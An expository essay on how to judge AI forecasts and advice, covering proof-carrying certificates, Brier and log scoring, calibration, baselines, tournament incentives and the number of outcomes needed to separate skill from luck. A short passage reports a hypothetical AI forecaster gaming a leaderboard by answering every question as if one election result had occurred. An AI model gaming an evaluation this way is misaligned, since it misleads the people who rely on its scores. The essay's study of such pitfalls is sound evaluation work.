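# Judging AI forecasts and strategic advice by their track record

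## What would it take to certify a forecast or a piece of advice?

A forecast is a statement about a future event, often with a probability attached. Advice recommends one course of action over another, usually based on forecasts of what each would bring. Both now come from machines as well as people. Several start-ups sell AI forecasting systems, which combine a language model such as ChatGPT or Claude with a scaffold (the prompts, search tools and other code that lead the model through a long piece of research). According to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026), one of these firms, Mantic, supplies a large American company with likely scenarios for regulation in its sector and has worked for the British government. The co-founder of another, FutureSearch, thinks its forecasts could help decide which medical treatments to fund.

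People who rely on AI forecasts or advice need grounds for believing them. One possible ground is a certificate, which is evidence that comes with a single output and that a simple, trusted checker can verify without trusting whoever produced the output. Another is a track record, the scored history of one source's forecasts or recommendations. Certificates are often available for mathematics and software but not for forecasts and advice, for reasons that have little to do with the weaknesses of present AI systems. People therefore have to judge forecasts and advice mainly by the source's track record.

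### How a certificate works

The standard example is proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula devised in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) for computers that have to run programs written by strangers. A cryptographic signature can establish that a trusted person wrote a program, but Necula calls this weak because even trusted people make mistakes and occasionally act in bad faith. Under his scheme, the recipient ignores the author's identity and publishes a safety policy, a formal statement of what a program may do. The author must then send a proof that the program obeys the policy.

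Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, had already built a working example. They wanted applications to be able to load packet filters, small programs that pick out the network traffic an application needs, into the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a faulty program can do great damage. The kernel's designer first writes a policy stating which memory a loaded program may read and which it may write. In one small case, a program receives the address of a two-word table entry. It may read both words but may write the second only if the first is not zero. A mechanical procedure then works backward through the program, from the last instruction to the first, and builds a single logical formula. Each instruction that loads from an address adds the condition that the address be readable, and each instruction that stores to one adds the condition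 that it be writable. A proof of the formula guarantees that no instruction will break the policy.

The program's author has to find the proof, which may be hard, but checking it is easy. The recipient derives the formula itself from the program it received, then checks that the attached proof proves that formula. For the packet filters, this one-time check took between 1 and 3 milliseconds, and the filters then ran with no further checks. If somebody alters the program or the proof on the way, either the check fails or the program is still safe. The recipient still has to trust the checker and the policy, but Necula estimates that a naive checker takes only a couple of pages of code.

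The same idea works for ordinary computations. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) begins with a program that decides whether the points of a network can be coloured red and blue so that every link joins a red point to a blue one. A conventional program answers only yes or no, and the user has to trust it. A certifying program also provides the colouring if the answer is yes, or a closed loop with an odd number of links if the answer is no. The colours would have to alternate around the loop, which is impossible with an odd number of links. The user can therefore check this answer without knowing whether the program is reliable in general.

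AI systems can work under the same discipline. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026), AI agents wrote every line of code and every proof in a set of verification tools, and no human reviewed either. The tools use solvers, programs that can report, for instance, that no path of attack on a system exists. They accept such a report only if a verified checker accepts its certificate. All 3,726 solver queries from 20 software packages passed. The project also found that four solvers, including z3, which is widely used and has a good reputation, sometimes report that no solution exists when one does.

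Certificates have a limit even here that will also matter for forecasts. A human still has to write or approve the specification the checker uses, and Philipp concedes that a wrong specification can pass review and stay in force. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) argues that a validated tool ensures the verdict on a formal object is correct, so a theorem that a proof assistant accepts does follow from the axioms, but no tool ensures that the formal object expresses what the author meant to claim.

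### The case of the 7% forecast

The blogger Scott Alexander described testing FutureSearch's system in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026). Some Silicon Valley philanthropists had started a project to end respiratory infections such as the common cold, and he asked how likely the US rate of these infections was to halve by 2040. After five minutes, and for $8, the system gave 7%, with an explanation and 212 sources. Alexander then tried a rival system, Preseen, which gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster, someone with a top record in past forecasting tournaments, who said 5 to 10% depending on how one read the wording.

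A checker given the question, the number 7% and all 212 sources would not have enough information to accept or reject the forecast. The network-colouring checker worked because it could inspect the network. Whether colds will have halved by 2040 depends on trials, approvals and habits over the next fourteen years, which no document from 2026 contains. "Ideally we would wait until 2040 and see," Alexander writes.

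Waiting for the outcome would not settle the question either. If colds do halve, the 7% forecast could still have been right, since events with a 7% chance happen about one time in fourteen. If colds do not halve, that is consistent with 7%, but also with 1% or 30%. A single event can refute only forecasts of 0% and 100%, because only those rule something out. An outcome is still evidence for one forecast over another, though often very weak evidence. If colds fail to halve, FutureSearch's system will have given a 93% chance to what happened and Preseen's 91.2%, a ratio of 1.02 to 1. Even between the 7% forecast and an unconsidered guess of 50%, the ratio would be less than two to one.

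In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), Alexander complains that top forecasters, human and machine, underestimate AI every year. For example, in the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% chance to an AI system solving a Millennium Problem (one of seven famous mathematical problems that carry a million-dollar prize) within the year. Some experts think the forecasters did nothing wrong. They point out that a forecast of 95% should fail one time in twenty, and that because AI capabilities rise together, a string of misses may amount to one large miss. The Millennium Problem forecast alone cannot settle who is right.

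A deeper difficulty is that the quality of a forecast depends on what people could know when the forecaster made it. If a chemist discovers a cheap, universal antiviral by chance in 2033 and colds all but vanish, 7% may still have been the right figure for July 2026. If colds persist, a careless 7% that ignored half the evidence would look as good as a careful one. The checker should therefore test a claim like "7% is the probability that the evidence of July 2026 supports", but that would require the best forecast attainable from that evidence, which nobody has.

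People disagree about how much forecasts can improve even in fields with thousands of past results. In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026), Alexander disagrees with Daniel Reeves, who co-authored a 2010 study of sports games and film takings. In that study, prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a forecast, had a typical error only 3% smaller than that of simple statistical models on sports and 6% smaller on films. Reeves takes this to suggest that the models were already near the limit and that the remaining error is chance. Alexander replies that leagues deliberately keep games hard to predict, using salary caps and drafts to even out the teams, so a small gain there may represent a good deal of skill. The limit is far more open to argument for a one-off question about colds in 2040 than for sports, where seasons repeat.

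A checker could at least go through the reasoning behind the number, as some engineers want. Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, attaches machine-checkable certificates to the steps around a language model. One of them looks for claims in an answer that the system's own retrieved documents contradict. In a test on a public question-answering benchmark, it caught every contradiction that Koomullil had planted, with a false-block rate of 6.4%. Such a tool would be useful on the 212 sources. For example, it could flag any source that contradicts the claim in FutureSearch's explanation that rhinovirus infections fell only modestly during the COVID lockdowns. However, Koomullil distinguishes verifying a computation from verifying correctness "against external reality", which he does not attempt. Suppose that a forecaster had reached 7% by multiplying a 50% chance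 that the science works, a 35% chance that regulators approve a product in time and a 40% chance that enough people use it. A checker could certify the multiplication, but not whether 35% was the right estimate for approval.

The wording of a forecast can also fail to capture the intended claim. "Halving colds" could mean half as many infections or half as many people who catch one in a given year, and a forecaster has to know which. FutureSearch also warned in its explanation that "Measurement may be impossible", because the United States doesn't routinely count colds across the population and the pandemic distorted the baseline years. If that is right, 2040 may pass without an official answer.

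### Forecasts, recommendations and strategic choices

The project against colds helps distinguish three kinds of output that an AI system or a consultant might produce. They differ in how much we ever learn about them from what happens.

Some forecasts resolve, meaning that someone can establish the outcome and record it under rules the question writer set in advance. One such question, who will win the next election in Nepal, appeared in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament in which people and AI systems answer about fifty questions of this kind. The forecast about colds was also meant to resolve, and it would if there were a proper national count.

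A recommendation can be checked only for the action that somebody takes. FutureSearch's system offered, as a follow-up, to rank nasal sprays, vaccines and air cleaning by how likely they were to make a real difference. A funder who acts on such a ranking and puts the money into sprays will eventually learn how the sprays did, but not what the same money would have done for vaccines. The sprays could fail and still have been the best choice, or succeed when vaccines would have done better. Converting the advice into a probability does not solve this problem. Alexander imagines a user who asks an AI system whether to marry someone and is given, instead of a yes or no, an 85% chance of divorce within five years. That forecast can be checked only if the couple marry, and the user may decide not to because of it.

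de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, who works with Preseen, adds that the probability of one outcome on its own gives a decision maker little to go on. A decision calls for an understanding of why something is likely and what would make it less so, across a large space of alternatives. Advice is accordingly a bundle of forecasts about different courses of action, most of which nobody will follow. It also contains a judgment about what the decision maker wants, which no outcome tests.

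Some strategic and research choices may never be shown to be right or wrong. For example, there is no set date or agreed rule for deciding whether philanthropists should have gone after colds rather than malaria or something nobody has thought of. Success might come decades later and have many causes. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander explains that he wants to ask AI forecasters which strategies are most likely to lower existential risk, the risk of a catastrophe that ends humanity or its prospects. If no catastrophe comes, nobody will be able to tell whether the strategy prevented one or whether none was coming.

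### Evidence about the source

Instead of a certificate, a track record provides evidence about the person or system that produced the output. McConnell and colleagues make a distinction about software that applies well here. Ordinary testing runs a program on inputs whose correct outputs the tester already has. The results are evidence about the program, but they don't establish whether it will be right on the next input. A certificate shows directly whether the output for that input is correct. A track record is a form of testing, but it is weaker than ordinary program testing because the tester never learns the correct probability, only whether each event happened.

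A source's probabilities can be tested against many outcomes, though not against one. If it has given 7% to several hundred events and about 7% of them have happened, its 7% forecasts are calibrated. Koomullil conjectures, without a proof, that no system can prove its own confidence scores calibrated without labelled data from outside, which for a forecaster would mean outcomes. Metaculus (2026), the platform that runs the Cup, has set up FutureEval, which continuously scores AI systems on questions still open when they answer and compares them with human forecasters. Its stated aim is to help organisations see when they can trust AI forecasts. Alexander even speaks of certifying a forecasting algorithm because it does best on a benchmark. This would certify the source rather than any single forecast, so Necula's complaint about signatures still applies in a milder form. A track record is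 much better evidence than a name, but a source with an excellent record can still be wrong about a particular event.

The record also has to carry over to the question at hand, and it may not. About a year before *The AI Forecasting Agenda* appeared, the Forecasting Research Institute, which tests human and AI forecasters, tried AI systems on conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if a given event occurs or a given action is taken. The systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions, and most advice consists of conditional forecasts. The experts Alexander consulted expect this gap to close gradually, but thought AI systems still trailed the top superforecasters on conditional questions.

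People who rely on a track record must judge which questions it covers, and they may be tempted to exclude those where they dislike the forecast. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander reports asking both AI systems about a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI development, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch's system gave it a 1% chance and Preseen's gave it 2.2%. His own movement had recently put money and energy into securing such a treaty. He concluded that the question lay outside the range in which these systems are probably good, and he may well be right, since their records consist mostly of short-term questions about familiar kinds of event. He also admits that it is "a bad look" to reject the forecasters the first time they seriously challenge his view of the world.

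## How are forecasts scored once the outcomes are known?

A scoring rule turns a stated probability and an outcome into a number, and a track record is largely an average of such numbers. The most widely used rule is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, averaged over all the forecasts, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If colds have halved by 2040, FutureSearch's forecast of 7% will score (0.07 − 1)², or about 0.86. If they have not, it will score 0.07², or about 0.005. Somebody who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

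The main alternative is the logarithmic score, the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Higher log scores are better, and the best possible is 0. The 7% forecast would score −0.07 if colds persist and −2.66 if they halve. The difference between two forecasters' log scores is the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities, so the ratio of 1.02 to 1 between FutureSearch and Preseen means a difference of 0.02.

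A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets a Brier score of 1, which later good forecasts can offset, but a log score of minus infinity, which they can't. The mathematics department at the University of York has run football prediction tournaments for years, and MacKay (2025) recalls in *Who has the best probabilities?* that it switched from Brier to log scores after 2014. Some players then put 100% on one result towards the end and finished on minus infinity. MacKay thinks this score is sometimes accurate, since a gambler who bets everything on the wrong outcome is bankrupt.

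### Why honest probabilities score best

A scoring rule is strictly proper if forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting the probability they actually believe. The proof for the Brier score takes a few lines. Suppose that an event has probability q and the forecaster reports p. With probability q the event happens and the score is (1 − p)². With probability 1 − q it does not, and the score is p². The expected score is therefore

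q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster cannot change q(1 − q). The other term, (p − q)², is smallest when p = q. Nobody knows the true q for a real event, but the algebra is the same if q stands for the probability the forecaster believes.

Rules that look just as reasonable can fail this test. Suppose a tournament penalized forecasters by the gap between probability and outcome, without squaring it. Someone who believed the chance was 70% would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% but only 0.30 for saying 100%. Any forecaster who thought one outcome more likely than the other would minimize their expected penalty by claiming certainty.

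The formula also separates chance from misjudgment. The term q(1 − q) comes from chance, which no forecaster can control, so even a perfect forecast of a fair coin scores 0.25 on average. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, therefore warns medical researchers not to treat a score of 0 as the mark of a perfect model. A model can only score 0 by predicting 0% or 100% for every patient and never being wrong, which probably indicates an error. The term (p − q)² comes from the forecaster's misjudgment, and it is small. A forecast that is ten percentage points off adds 0.01 to the average score, whether the true probability is 10% or 50%.

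The log score is also strictly proper, but it penalizes errors near 0% and 100% much more heavily. Suppose one forecaster says 0.1% when the true probability is 1%, and another says 50.9% when it is 50%. Both are off by 0.9 percentage points, and the Brier score penalizes the two errors equally, but the log score penalizes the first more than eighty times as much. This is a strong argument for using the log score on questions about rare disasters, where a tenfold error may matter a great deal.

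There are infinitely many proper scores, and they can rank the same forecasters differently. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an event with a true probability of 70% and two forecasters who say 90% and 51%. The Brier score favours the 51% forecast, while the spherical score, which is also proper, favours the 90%. The choice of score also matters when developers use scores to train AI forecasters. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares language models trained on news questions with five different strictly proper scores as the reward. Although all five reward honesty in expectation, the resulting forecasters behaved differently.

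### Calibration and discrimination

An average score does not show what a forecaster is good or bad at. Suppose someone forecasts whether each of ten bills will pass a parliament, giving five an 80% chance and five a 20% chance.

| Stated probability | Outcomes (1 = passed) | Share that passed | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 60% | 1.40 |
| 20% | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 20% | 0.80 |

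The Brier score is 2.20 divided by 10, or 0.22. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split such a score into three parts. Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* makes the parts easy to see by scoring two imaginary forecasters on the same events. The first always forecasts the base rate, which is 40% here because four of the ten bills passed, and scores 0.24. The second sorts the bills into the same groups as the real forecaster but gives each group the share that actually passed, so 80% becomes 60% and 20% stays the same. This forecaster scores 0.20.

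The three parts are differences between these scores:

- **Uncertainty** is the base-rate forecaster's score, 0.24. It depends only on the events.
- **Calibration error** is what the real forecaster lost by attaching the wrong numbers to the groups, 0.22 − 0.20 = 0.02.
- **Discrimination** is what the sorting was worth once the numbers were right, 0.24 − 0.20 = 0.04.

The real forecaster's score is uncertainty plus calibration error minus discrimination, and 0.24 + 0.02 − 0.04 does give 0.22. In general, if f is the share of all events that happened, fₖ the share in group k, pₖ the probability stated for that group and wₖ the group's share of the forecasts, Murphy's formula is

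Brier score = f(1 − f) + Σ wₖ(pₖ − fₖ)² − Σ wₖ(fₖ − f)².

Murphy's own names for the last two terms were reliability and resolution, and the second has nothing to do with a question resolving.

The forecaster who said 40% ten times has no calibration error, since 40% of the bills passed. But those forecasts wouldn't help a lobbyist decide which bills to worry about, so the discrimination term is zero. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) gives the example of a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster alternates between 100% and 0% and is always right, while another says 50% every day. Both are calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second has a score of 0.25.

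Foster and Hart also consider a forecaster who says 75% on the wet days and 25% on the dry ones. This forecaster is badly calibrated but scores 0.0625, far better than the calibrated forecaster who always says 50%. A user who noticed that it always rained on the 75% days and never on the 25% days could correct the numbers and have a perfect forecast. Foster and Hart prove that one can make such corrections without hindsight, by replacing each forecast with the frequency of rain on earlier days that had the same forecast. Poor discrimination can't be corrected this way, because changing the forecast given to each group of days adds no knowledge of which days are alike. They conclude that the Brier score is a better test of expertise than calibration alone, especially because a forecaster can always find a way to be calibrated in the long run, whatever the weather does.

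Both parts are hard to measure with few forecasts. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gave five events an 80% chance each, there would be about a one-in-four chance that three or fewer happened, so the calibration error in the example may be bad luck. When forecasters use many different probabilities, the analyst also has to decide which ones to group together. If each forecast were its own group, every group would have a success rate of 0% or 100%, and any forecaster would appear to discriminate perfectly.

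### Scores against a baseline

A raw Brier score means little by itself because its uncertainty term depends on the base rate. A forecaster who always states the base rate scores 0.25 where it rains on half of all days and 0.09 where it rains on one day in ten. Hoessly simulated patients whose risks followed those in two medical datasets. A perfect model typically scored 0.168 on one, while a model that overstated the risks by ten percentage points typically scored 0.064 on the other. Lower scores are meant to be better, but the second model was much worse.

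Brier scores can depend much more on the questions than on which AI system answers them. In one comparison of seven language models, *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) attributes 85.2% of the variation in Brier scores to which question the models were answering and 0.5% to which model answered it. The paper cautions against applying these figures to every leaderboard, because seven models are too few to estimate the 0.5% figure precisely. Still, the figures suggest that two systems tested on different questions could easily be ranked in the wrong order.

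A better measure is the forecaster's edge, which is how much its score beats a baseline's on the same questions. In the parliament example, the edge over the base rate is 0.24 − 0.22 = 0.02. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026), a benchmark for AI forecasters, uses the price on the prediction market Polymarket as the baseline. Suppose the market price is 60% and an AI system forecasts 80%. If the event happens, the market scores 0.16 and the system 0.04, for an edge of 0.12. If it does not, the system's edge is 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28. On average, the system gains 0.04 per question if the true probability is 80% and loses 0.04 if it is 60%. A system that copies the market gets zero. The edge is still a proper score, because the system's forecast cannot change a price that the organisers have already recorded.

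The choice of baseline can make a forecaster look better or worse. Siegert argues that the baseline should be the best forecast that is easily available, and that the long-run average often isn't. His example is 27 years of computer forecasts of European summer temperatures, judged on a score similar to Brier's but designed for quantities instead of yes-or-no events, where lower is better. The forecasts scored 0.138 degrees and the long-run record scored 0.22, so the forecasts seem to be 37% better. A simple forecast based on the previous summer scored 0.18, which cuts the improvement to 23%. Similarly, an AI system that beats the base rate on political questions may only be repeating the market price.

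Some evaluators score forecasters relative to one another. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) subtracts the score of the median of the 11 preceding forecasts on the same question, each by a different person. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) subtracts the average score of all the AI systems that answered the question, so that a system cannot improve its ranking by skipping hard questions. ForecastBench, an ongoing test of AI forecasters, estimates the difficulty of each question. These adjustments remove much of the unfairness, but they make a forecaster's score depend partly on how good the others were.

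Even a good baseline does not make scores on different sets of questions fully comparable. Many evaluators divide by the baseline's score, but this can make the same error look almost three times as bad where rain is rare. An error of ten points adds 0.01 to the score in both the wet place and the dry one, which is 4% of the baseline's score in the wet place and 11% in the dry one. MacKay concludes that there is no fair way to compare scores from tournaments with different events.

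### What a prize for first place does

The proof that forecasters should report their true probabilities assumes that they want the best expected score, but many want to come first. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, model forecasters who care about beating a rival as well as about their own score, and find that they should typically push their probabilities towards 0% or 100%. A well-calibrated forecaster who does this will appear overconfident to anyone who assumes the reports are honest.

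Witkowski and colleagues give an example in which two forecasters compete on a single event. Ann believes the event has an 80% chance of happening and expects Bob to say 90%. If she reports 80%, she beats him only if the event does not happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 95%, she beats him if it does happen, which she thinks has an 80% chance. Exaggerating worsens her expected Brier score by 0.0225 but makes her four times as likely to win.

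Some forecasters submit the entry they think gives them the best chance of winning, even if it differs from their own estimates. Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning contests, runs one every year on American college basketball. Andrew Landgraf, who won in 2017, told Kaggle that he had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five. A contestant who is already ahead has the opposite incentive, to be more cautious. MacKay was leading York's first tournament with a few matches left, so he replaced his own estimates with more cautious ones to stop the second-placed player, his head of department, from catching up. He then realised that his new numbers were almost exactly the bookmakers' odds, which the head of department had been submitting all along.

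AI developers competing for the top of a leaderboard face the same temptation. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine a system in 2023 forecasting American politics for 2025, with the presidential election looking like an even bet. The system could pick a winner and answer every other question as if that candidate had won. Half the time it would do terribly, and the other half it would probably beat every honest system.

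A contest may pick the wrong winner even if everyone is honest. The simplest case in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) is a tournament of 100 questions that all have a true probability of 50%. A perfect forecaster's squared errors add up to exactly 25. A contestant who says 40% or 60% at random will average 26, but luck moves that total by about one point either way, so this contestant beats the perfect forecaster about 15% of the time. In a field of hundreds, some of the less accurate contestants will almost certainly be lucky. Aldous simulated 300 contestants whose typical errors ranged evenly from 0 to 30 percentage points, on questions with a variety of true probabilities. The winner was most often around the 100th most accurate, and the very best never won. The most accurate contestants made nearly identical forecasts and so got nearly identical scores, while the others'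 scores were spread more widely above and below theirs.

Aldous admits that his model is simplified, since its contestants err independently, while real ones read the same news and tend to err in the same direction. When he assumed that even the best contestants were typically 15 points off, the more accurate ones did win more often, though less reliably than one might guess. His result is therefore most worrying for contests among very good forecasters. It does not undermine comparisons between two forecasters, because the more accurate one usually scores better.

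Organisers could avoid rewarding exaggeration by paying every forecaster in proportion to a proper score. Witkowski and colleagues prove that a contest that picks a single winner by a fixed rule cannot always make honesty strictly the best strategy. A forecaster can report infinitely many probabilities, but the rule has only finitely many possible results, so some dishonest reports must do as well as the honest one.

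The proposed solution is a lottery. Each contestant starts with an equal chance of winning, which then rises or falls with the gap between their score and the average score of the others. In the example with Ann and Bob, Ann would expect a 50.5% chance of winning if she gave her honest forecast of 80%, and 49.4% if she said 95%, so she again does best by being honest. However, the lottery hardly favours the better forecaster. With 300 contestants, nobody could have more than a 1 in 150 chance of winning.

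To fix this, Witkowski and colleagues hold a separate lottery for each question and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If the events are independent, the chance that the most accurate forecaster wins approaches certainty as the number of questions grows. No contest can guarantee this for dependent events. For example, a hundred questions that all depend on a single fact provide no more evidence about the forecasters than one question would.

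## How many outcomes does it take to tell skill from luck?

A hundred questions can be too few to show whether a forecaster is better than the baseline, because luck can easily make a better forecaster score worse than the baseline or one with no edge score better. The number needed depends mainly on how far the forecaster's probabilities are from the baseline's. If they typically differ by five percentage points, it takes thousands of questions.

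### The basic calculation

Suppose that a market gives every event a probability b, an AI system gives it p, and the system is right. Its edge on one question is

(b − x)² − (p − x)² = b² − p² + 2(p − b)x,

where x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Since x has an average of p and a variance of p(1 − p), the edge has an average of (p − b)² and a variance of 4(p − b)²p(1 − p).

If the system forecasts 55% and the market is at 50%, the system gains 0.0475 when the event happens and loses 0.0525 when it does not. It gains slightly more often than it loses, so its average gain is 0.0025 per question, about a twentieth of what it gains or loses on any single question.

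Statisticians usually accept an edge as real if the measured average is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. The standard error is the typical size of the luck in an average, and it shrinks with the square root of the number of questions. A forecaster with no edge would fail to stay within that range only 5% of the time. A real edge should also have a good chance of passing the test, conventionally 80%, which requires the true edge to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors above zero. Squaring 2.80 gives 7.84, so the number of independent questions needed is

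n = 7.84 × 4p(1 − p)/(p − b)².

A system that correctly gives events a 55% chance when the market gives them 50% needs about 3,100 questions to show its edge, while one that correctly gives them 60% needs about 750.

These numbers look discouraging beside a common rule of thumb. A participant in the Good Judgment Project, the tournament that identified the original superforecasters, writes in *the forecasting proficiency test* that it takes about 100 questions to tell consistently accurate forecasters from lucky guessers. The formula gives a similar number when the gap is large, since someone who correctly says 75% against a baseline of 50% needs only 94 questions. A hundred questions can therefore separate a well-informed person from a guesser, but few forecasters will repeatedly find a busy market off by 25 points.

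The formula calls for about 3,100 outcomes, but telling a coin that lands heads 55% of the time from a fair one takes only about 780 tosses. The coin test needs fewer because it assumes that one of the two probabilities is exactly right. If the market were exactly right, the system would lose 0.0025 per question instead of breaking even. That would double the difference the test has to detect and cut the outcomes needed to about a quarter. In practice the system and the market are both usually wrong to some degree, so 3,100 is the safer figure.

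MacKay gives an upper bound on the standard error of the difference between two forecasters' average Brier scores, which can be calculated without knowing who is right. If their forecasts typically differ by ten percentage points, the standard error is at most 0.01 after 100 questions, so a lead below about 0.02 may be luck. MacKay won York's 2010 football forecasting tournament by 0.002 over 64 matches, and he concludes from this bound that he probably got lucky. The other leading players' ranks were uncertain by three to five places either way.

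### Why Foresight Arena asks for more

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that a system on Foresight Arena needs about 350 predictions to prove an edge of 0.02 over the market, 2,200 for an edge of 0.008, and 15,500 for an edge of 0.003. With the market at 50%, the formula above gives a similar number for an edge of 0.02, about 360, but only 2,600 for an edge of 0.003.

The two calculations differ in what they hold constant. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov assume that the system always disagrees with the market by 15 points, however small its edge. The luck in a score depends on the size of the disagreement, so in their calculation it stays the same as the edge shrinks, and halving the edge quadruples the number of questions. In the basic calculation a smaller edge comes from a smaller disagreement, which also means less luck, so halving the edge only doubles the number. (Their test also looks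 only for systems better than the market, not worse, which lowers 7.84 to about 6.2.)

A system that moved 15 points from the market and was exactly right would have an edge of 0.0225. If its edge is only 0.003, the true probability must on average be about 8.5 points from the market's, so the system is moving in the right direction but nearly twice as far as it should. The figure of 15,500 applies to a system that overreacts this much. A system that moved 5.5 points and was exactly right would have the same 0.003 edge, and it would take about a sixth as many questions to show it.

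An evaluator can tell which case applies before any outcomes are known by comparing the system's forecasts with the market's. The Foresight Arena paper has no live results yet, but its best simulated forecaster beat the market by 0.0049 over 350 predictions, with a standard error of 0.0036. That standard error implies that its forecasts typically differed from the market's by about 7 points rather than 15. With differences of that size, it would need about 1,200 predictions to show that its edge wasn't luck, whereas the paper's formula gives 5,800.

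Nechepurenko and Shuvalov suggest scoring only the questions on which a system clearly disagrees with the market. Their variance formula implies that larger disagreements increase the standard error, although they argue the reverse. The better argument is that larger disagreements increase a correct forecaster's expected lead over the market even faster than they increase the noise from luck. Questions on which the system copies the market add neither lead nor noise. If a system copies the market on nine questions out of ten and correctly estimates 60% on the tenth when the market is at 50%, it takes 750 disagreements, and so 7,500 questions, to tell its skill from luck.

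### Related questions

The formula assumes that questions are independent. If ten questions concern the same election, a forecaster who misjudges it will probably do badly on all ten.

Survey statisticians have a standard correction. If questions come in groups of m, and ρ measures how closely scores within a group resemble each other (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they are identical), then n questions are worth only

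n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. This number is the effective sample size. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested the correction on benchmarks of mathematics and programming. When 100 maths problems came from 100 different templates, a language model's score typically varied by 2.7 percentage points from one draw of problems to the next. When they were ten variants of each of ten templates, it varied by 9.2 points. With the ρ of 0.74 that Qiu estimated, those 100 problems are worth about 13. An analyst who treated them as independent would calculate 95% confidence intervals that contained the true score only 51% of the time.

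Forecasts seem to be less alike than maths problems from the same template. For forecasts that the same language model made on the same prediction market at different dates, *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models* (2026) reports values of ρ from 0.008 for one model to 0.141 for GPT-5-mini. At 0.141, 750 questions in groups of ten would be worth about 330 independent ones. None of these studies measured ρ for different questions about one election, where it might be higher or lower.

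Adding questions about the same events soon stops helping. However many questions an evaluator writes about 20 events, the effective sample size cannot exceed 20/ρ, which is about 140 if ρ is 0.141. This limit is a particular problem for AI forecasting, because software can now write thousands of questions but can't increase the number of independent events to ask about. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a system that wrote 1,499 questions and resolved them automatically, with five annulled.

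A record that covers only a few groups also gives a poor estimate of ρ. In Qiu's most extreme test, all 40 programming tasks came from one software project, and the intervals from a standard method of adjusting for groups never contained the true score. Qiu instead estimates ρ from other systems' results. Estimates from ten earlier submissions to the programming benchmark predicted the typical extra variation for 119 others to within 3%, as long as the tasks came from at least two projects. Evaluators could do the same for forecasting, since several platforms publish many systems' scores on the same questions.

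### Events that almost never happen

A track record on rare disasters often contains no cases where the disaster happened. If an event has probability r on each of n independent occasions, the chance that it never happens is (1 − r)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when r is about 3/n. After n occasions without the event, we can therefore conclude with 95% confidence only that its probability on each occasion is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

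If an AI system gives a 0.1% chance to each of 300 possible disasters and none happens, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1%, so the record is consistent with risks up to ten times as high as the system stated. It would take 3,000 cases without a disaster to bring the limit down to 0.1%. If the true risk were exactly 0.1%, there would be only a 5% chance of all 3,000 passing without one. A clean record is therefore likely to confirm that a risk is below some level only if the risk is well below that level.

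Scoring the forecasts does not solve this problem. Over those 300 questions, the forecaster who said 0.1% would beat one who said 1% by a total of 0.03 in squared error. By comparison, someone who says 60% beats someone who says 50% by 0.09 on a single question if the event happens.

### Questions with distant answers

Forecasters cannot learn from a question until it resolves. If a forecaster answers r questions a year, each with a horizon of h years, n of them will have resolved after about n/r + h years. Someone who entered four contests a year the size of the Metaculus Cup would answer about 200 questions a year. At that rate, building a record of 750 resolved questions would take a little under four years if they resolve quickly, and about fourteen years if each has a ten-year horizon.

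Asking all 750 ten-year questions at once would save four years, but they would all resolve after the same decade, and one pandemic or war could upset many of the forecasts together. With a ρ of 0.008 between every pair, the 750 questions would give as much information as about 107 independent ones. With a ρ of 0.141, they would give as much as seven. These values are illustrative, since nobody knows the right figure for a decade of mixed questions.

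AI systems may be able to build a track record faster by answering questions about the past. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) samples 3,000 of the more than 600,000 resolved markets on Polymarket. A system could answer all of them in a day, but such backtests are open to leakage, where a system can score well because it already knows the answers.

### The luckiest of many

A 5% chance of error is tolerable when an evaluator tests one system. But suppose 100 systems with no edge enter a contest. Each has a 2.5% chance of appearing significantly better than the market, so if their luck is independent, there is a 92% chance that at least one will.

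The winner's lead can also be about as large as one produced by real skill. If all 100 systems differ from the market by ten points, the luckiest will typically finish 750 questions with a measured edge of about 0.009, close to the true edge of 0.01 for a system that correctly forecast 60% against the market's 50%. The same kind of luck decided Aldous's simulated tournaments. A developer who privately tries 100 versions of a system and publishes only the best one's record creates the same problem, and nobody outside the company can see the other 99.

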